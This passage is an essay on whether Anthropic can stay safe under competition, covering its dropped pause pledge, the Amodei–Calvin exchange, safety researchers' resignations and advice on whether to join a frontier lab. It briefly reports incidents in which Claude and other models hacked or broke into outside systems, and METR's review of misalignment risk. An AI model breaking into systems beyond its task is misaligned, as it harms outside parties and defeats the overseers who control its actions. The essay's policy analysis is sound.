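The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter security and filters on dangerous questions. These measures took extra work, but the policy did not require a halt. An exception added in October 2024 also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic said so publicly and pressed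 the government to act.

On 24 February 2026 the company removed the promise altogether. Under the new version, it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and its plans for reducing them. It promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was giving in to the market, and presented the change as a practical response to politics and science. Anthropic had hoped that governments would follow its rules with their own, but they had not, and tests for dangerous abilities had given unclear results.

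Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Whether that is right depends on how much risk Anthropic's models add and how much its research and example remove, and nobody can measure either well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while its research and example reduce the danger from other developers by 3 points. If a pause ended all of that influence, the total risk would rise by 1 point. If the influence removes only 1 point, perhaps because Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals hurry, the same pause would lower the risk by 1 point. A short pause would probably not end all of the influence, either. The argument could be correct, but the people making it profit if it is, and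 they are also the ones estimating the numbers.

The pledge is a better test of the incentive argument than anything Samuel had in 2024. Anthropic's lobbying concerned rules that others would write, and its data collection had little to do with catastrophes. Anthropic wrote the pledge for itself, to cover situations in which safety and speed conflict, and it cited its rivals' speed when it dropped the pledge. This supports Samuel's fourth step, that a company's own rules do not withstand competition.

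Kaplan's denial concerns motive, and he may well be sincere. But the incentive argument holds even if nobody is greedy. Leaders who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would also have dropped the promise if they believed that a lone pause would only hand the lead to someone worse. They would need a rule that binds all developers at once, which is Samuel's conclusion. Still, the market did not force Anthropic to drop the promise. The company raised $30 billion in the month it made the change and could have survived a pause of some months. It chose to remain at the frontier because its whole strategy depends on being there.

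Eight months later Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, Ortutay reported. This was the situation the promise was meant for. Amodei had by then called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, but Mowshowitz inferred from the prospectus that Anthropic would not do this on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

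### Amodei's list and Calvin's

The best evidence against Samuel is a list that Amodei published on X on 21 October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Two days earlier, Calvin had written that Anthropic was still not engaging with the heart of the complaints about its leaked bill. Constantin (2026) reported the exchange in *I take responsibility*, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted it with comments in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

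Amodei argues for a race to the top, which he wrote works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. His premise, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

He then named nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that were good for safety and bad for business. Four of them concern what it sells and to whom:

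- It put strict biological safeguards on its models, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it.
- It delayed the general release of its Mythos models.
- It refused the US defence department unrestricted use of its models.
- It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control.

The others were its support for SB 53 and for export controls on chips, its June policy proposals, its long safety reports, and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei didn't say how much most of these cost, but there is enough of a record to check two of them.

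Anthropic had its first Mythos model in February and made the class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. Amodei wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and the dates partly support this. In October, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that one ability, Anthropic gave up about half of its lead over that competitor by waiting four months to release the class generally.

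The Mythos delay was a real sacrifice of time, but it doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's finances much. In May, while most customers were still waiting for Mythos, investors put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of $965 billion, more than twice its February valuation. Growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45 per cent over three months, but Mowshowitz attributed that to unpopular models, a strong release from OpenAI and customers' worries about data retention, not to the delay. The May investment also undercuts Samuel's forecast, because investors rewarded a company that was holding back its best product.

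The defence dispute was riskier. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and the company had asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections whatever the outcome.

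The defence contract was worth at most $200 million. The larger danger was that the department's contractors would drop Claude too. In March Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the year's revenue by multiple billions of dollars. That forecast came from a party to the case, and by the autumn Anthropic was earning more than a billion dollars a week, which would have made even the full loss easier to bear. The quarrel also helped Claude reach the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. But nobody could have known the outcome in February, and a company that thought only of profit would probably have signed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, saying that it contained similar limits.

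Amodei publicly refused the defence department's terms on 26 February, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. Anthropic kept one rule despite a direct threat from the government, but gave up the other without being threatened by anyone. Competition may explain the difference. Anthropic could lose the department as a customer and still build the most capable models in the world, but it could not do so if it stopped training.

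Calvin's list of nine items is mostly about that race. It includes Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude now leading 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. It also includes the change to the RSP and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The rest concern what Anthropic has told the public and Congress: a letter in which it blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

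According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the chips, computing and automation ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, but granted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He maintained that his own list far outweighed Calvin's. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

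Amodei's list refutes the crude version of Samuel's thesis. A company that simply followed the money would not have done all nine things, and most of Anthropic's rivals did not do them. There is some evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's lead. OpenAI tightened its own biological safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, although it may have done so because its own tests gave the same warning. But if rivals now win customers by pointing out that their filters are looser, as Amodei says, then competition also partly favors weaker safeguards against biological weapons. The delay to Mythos slowed a release, but nothing on Amodei's list slowed the training of Anthropic's next model. Calvin lists the promise that could have done so among the things the company gave up.

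## What the argument implies for joining a "responsible" lab

Samuel gives no career advice. She tells people inside the companies only that they can blow the whistle. Some of her readers are probably thinking of working at one, though, because BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI risk, has used her article in its teaching. BlueDot draws a policy lesson from it, that voluntary corporate governance alone cannot solve coordination problems.

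A reader could accept all of this and still take a job at Anthropic. A badly run prison needs a conscientious doctor at least as much as a well-run one, and the doctor need not approve of the warden. If the thesis means only that every AI company makes serious compromises, it would rule out a great many other employers too. To get from "this company cannot be run ethically" to "you should not work there", a recruit has to settle four further questions:

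- Would the company behave any differently without this particular person?
- Does the job help the company build more capable models sooner?
- Does a safety hire make the company look more trustworthy than it is?
- Could the same person do more good somewhere else?

Some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, no matter how much good you do along the way. They can skip most of these questions, but they need evidence that the technology is that dangerous. Samuel's cases about lobbying, scraping and investment don't provide it. In 2026, several of Anthropic's own researchers gave their opinions on how dangerous the technology is.

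### The same premise, opposite conclusions

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, because they trusted no rival to do it as carefully. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of just getting on with their work.

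Two senior colleagues agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, made most of the incentive argument himself when he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

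Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, had left the safety team about ten days before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Many safety researchers he knows feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He doubts politicians will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what is happening at the frontier.

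Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, made a broader appeal in October. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he granted that there are real reasons to stay, especially insiders' access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, and he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacks time and people like them. This gives him a motive to make the appeal, though he can also offer them another place to work.

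The most careful case for joining comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the specification of Claude's character and behaviour. Yet he spends much of his explanation on reasons not to join. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and believes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies try to build it.

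Carlsmith joined because he thinks that in the actual world Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and that he might do good there even if it does not. A frontier developer can study frightening behaviour in the best models, share the evidence and support regulation with some authority. But he is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business. He therefore concedes much of Samuel's fourth step, and his case for joining relies mainly on what the company can do at little cost.

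In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in AI safety, defended people in Carlsmith's position in "Against SURA". SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies must stop whatever their rivals do, and that safety-minded employees must quit whatever their role and however their employer compares with others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition and summarises the argument. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and if the race continues, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to be in it. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he said his second choice was a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree among themselves.

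All these people accept that competition makes companies take risks, but they disagree about what would happen if the careful people left. Alexander expects the race to go on with worse people in the lead. Bengio and Coxon think the race continues partly because so many people treat it as inevitable.

The difficulty of alignment also matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if there is a global pause. Mass resignations would raise the chance of a pause from 10 to 20 per cent, but would also weaken the careful companies and so cut the chance of surviving without a pause by a tenth of its value. Someone who puts the chance of surviving without a pause at 80 per cent should oppose the resignations, because they lower the overall chance of survival from 81 to about 76 per cent. If someone else puts it at 20 per cent, the resignations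 raise the overall chance from 27 to about 32 per cent, so that person should welcome them. The two could still agree about everything Samuel wrote. Mowshowitz made a similar point about Anthropic, which he thinks looks great to anyone who believes its methods can solve the problem.

He also doubts one of the assumptions in Alexander's case. He thinks reasonable versions of SURA might improve the odds even if no pause follows, in which case both people in the example should favour them.

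Alexander's fallback has other weaknesses. It depends on the careful company having a lead it can use for safety work, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. It also depends on everyone correctly identifying the careful company. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan works out the same as that of people who openly want to dominate, with each group reasoning that it is the good guys and so must get there first. Bengio noted that each American company already makes this claim about itself.

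Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposed that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if no other company follows. The company would then need more safety researchers, so even an advocate of stopping has a reason to want some safety researchers to stay.

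### What a safety hire changes

*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues that turning down a safety job does not slow a company, because someone just as good will take it and won't care about extinction. Halberstadt is probably right that one refusal slows nothing, but it is doubtful that the replacement at Anthropic would be so indifferent, because its safety teams attract people who worry about extinction. Carlsmith was troubled that the company was already absorbing too much of the field's talent. If the next candidate is as able and as worried as the recruit, the recruit adds little, and Halberstadt's argument becomes a reason to work where fewer such people apply.

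Employees who act together are harder to replace. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. She also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had broken into outside systems, and she attributed these steps partly to the concerns behind the letter. But both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models, so the staff had made them somewhat more cautious without changing their course in a lasting way.

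The question about capabilities is awkward for alignment researchers, because customers want a model that follows instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers, including Amodei, did much of the early work on this method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's history, goes further, arguing that people twisted the whole idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities.

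The defence is that the same research may let people control a somewhat more advanced model, and then use that model to do more alignment research. Both effects are real, but their size depends on the job. A researcher who makes Claude more obedient helps Anthropic sell it. One who tests for dangerous abilities can make a launch slower and more expensive, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, though a reassuring result also removes an obstacle to release. Carlsmith's job has a different problem. He acknowledged that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their specification, and a better specification would do little to prevent that.

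Critics have focused most on credibility. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its pledges. The signatories include Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Such a mixed group doesn't share a view of what safety researchers should do, but if its accusation is right, every respected person who joins Anthropic makes the branding more convincing.

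Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, makes a more detailed case to Anthropic's staff. He argues that its leaders let early investors and recruits believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Two of those investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, got that impression, though some employees have said it was never an explicit commitment. Samin also cites the lobbying, the weakened RSP and doubts about the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He concludes that staff should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier company and either refuse to help with its capabilities work or demand much stronger governance. His evidence about private promises is hard to check, but a recruit can accept the practical conclusion without it because the changes to the RSP are public.

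Carlsmith tried to limit how much his joining Anthropic would count as an endorsement by publishing his doubts before he started. Hubinger and Marks did something similar as employees, which gave their words weight. A safety hire who says nothing in public probably only improves the company's reputation for safety, but one who speaks this openly can also damage it.

Leaving can also get attention. Fortune (2026) compared three resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But a promised bill is not yet a law, and Sharma's experience is a better guide to what most people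 who quit can expect. Halberstadt adds that resigning has far more influence than announcing that one could have had the job and didn't want it. That is true, but it would be odd to join a company mainly for the influence gained by resigning.

Outside evaluators depend less on luck. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it thought the company's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. An employee might have reached the same view but could not have published it with the same independence, although METR had to rely on Anthropic for access.

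### The right to warn

Samuel's suggestion that employees blow the whistle assumes they are free to do so. Two months before her article, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to protect staff who go public after other channels have failed.

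Samin reports that some of Anthropic's own severance agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. The company backed away from these terms in 2024, after critics attacked OpenAI for a similar practice.

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The law does not protect someone who goes to the press. Safety researchers have better legal protection than most of the engineers who train the models, because many of those engineers fall outside the law.

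Money can keep people quiet even if they have signed no agreement. Coxon told Axios (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now, admitted that they could bias him, and planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. He also settled in advance what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Any recruit can ask for the same terms, and would learn something about the lab if it refused.

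### Two offers

Suppose Anthropic's safety team and an outside evaluator both offer a job to a researcher who is good at finding dangerous behaviour in AI models. At Anthropic she would have better access and would find ten serious flaws a year, while the next candidate would find nine. At the evaluator she would find six a year, and the next candidate three. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible if Anthropic has more applicants.

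She would find more flaws herself at Anthropic, but she would add only one a year to the total found there, compared with three at the evaluator. Finding a flaw is useful only if the company fixes it. If Anthropic fixes 80 per cent of the flaws its staff find and 40 per cent of those outsiders find, she adds 0.8 fixes a year inside and 1.2 outside. With the staff rate at 80 per cent, the Anthropic job would lead to more fixes only if the company fixed fewer than about 27 per cent of the flaws outsiders found. This calculation leaves out what the rejected candidates do instead, which could matter a lot if the person who loses the Anthropic job to her would go to the evaluator.

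The two jobs differ less on capabilities than she might expect, because both consist of testing. At Anthropic, though, her managers could later move her to work that mainly makes Claude easier to sell. The outside evaluator looks better on credibility, provided it can publish bad results. If Anthropic pays for the evaluation and can veto publication, her name will make the company look about as respectable as if she worked there.

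She should probably take the evaluator's offer. Independent checks are scarcer than safety researchers at Anthropic, and they can change the company's incentives, which Samuel thought necessary. The answer would be different for someone whose skills are useful mainly at an AI company, as Carlsmith believes his are.

If she chooses Anthropic anyway, she should write down before her first day what would make her leave. Halberstadt recommends setting such red lines in public, and Samin asks staff to record in advance what evidence would change their minds. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote on LessWrong that they had done this. Some of the employee's red lines commit them to leaving if a named event happens, and others leave room for judgement. The published examples include a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, misleading the public about it, and the abolition of the Long-Term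 Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

The line about the RSP sounds firm, but the change of February 2026 showed a gap in it. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training by revising the policy, and the policy had always allowed revisions. A company that rewrites a rule through the proper procedure has arguably not violated it. Another LessWrong user asked what could count as a violation if this did not. The researcher would do better to write her conditions about what the company promises and does:

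- She leaves if Anthropic withdraws or weakens a written promise to hold back training or a release, unless something equally binding replaces it.
- She leaves if managers hide or misdescribe a test result that points to serious danger.
- She leaves if the company tries to stop her from warning a regulator.
- She leaves after a year if she cannot name a decision that her team's work changed.

Her condition about written promises would have applied on 24 February 2026, since nothing equally binding replaced the promise. She would then have heard Kaplan's argument against one company pausing on its own, which was already reflected in the RSP's 2024 exception for less careful rivals. If that argument persuades her, she should write a similar exception into her own conditions before she joins, while she has no salary or shares to lose by leaving it out.

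Rather than leave at once, she could tell her managers that she will leave in three months unless the company restores a binding commitment. She could also ask colleagues to do the same, since a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a whole team. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He was writing about the company, but an employee who joined for Carlsmith's reasons has a share of that duty, and the three months would be a good time to act on it.
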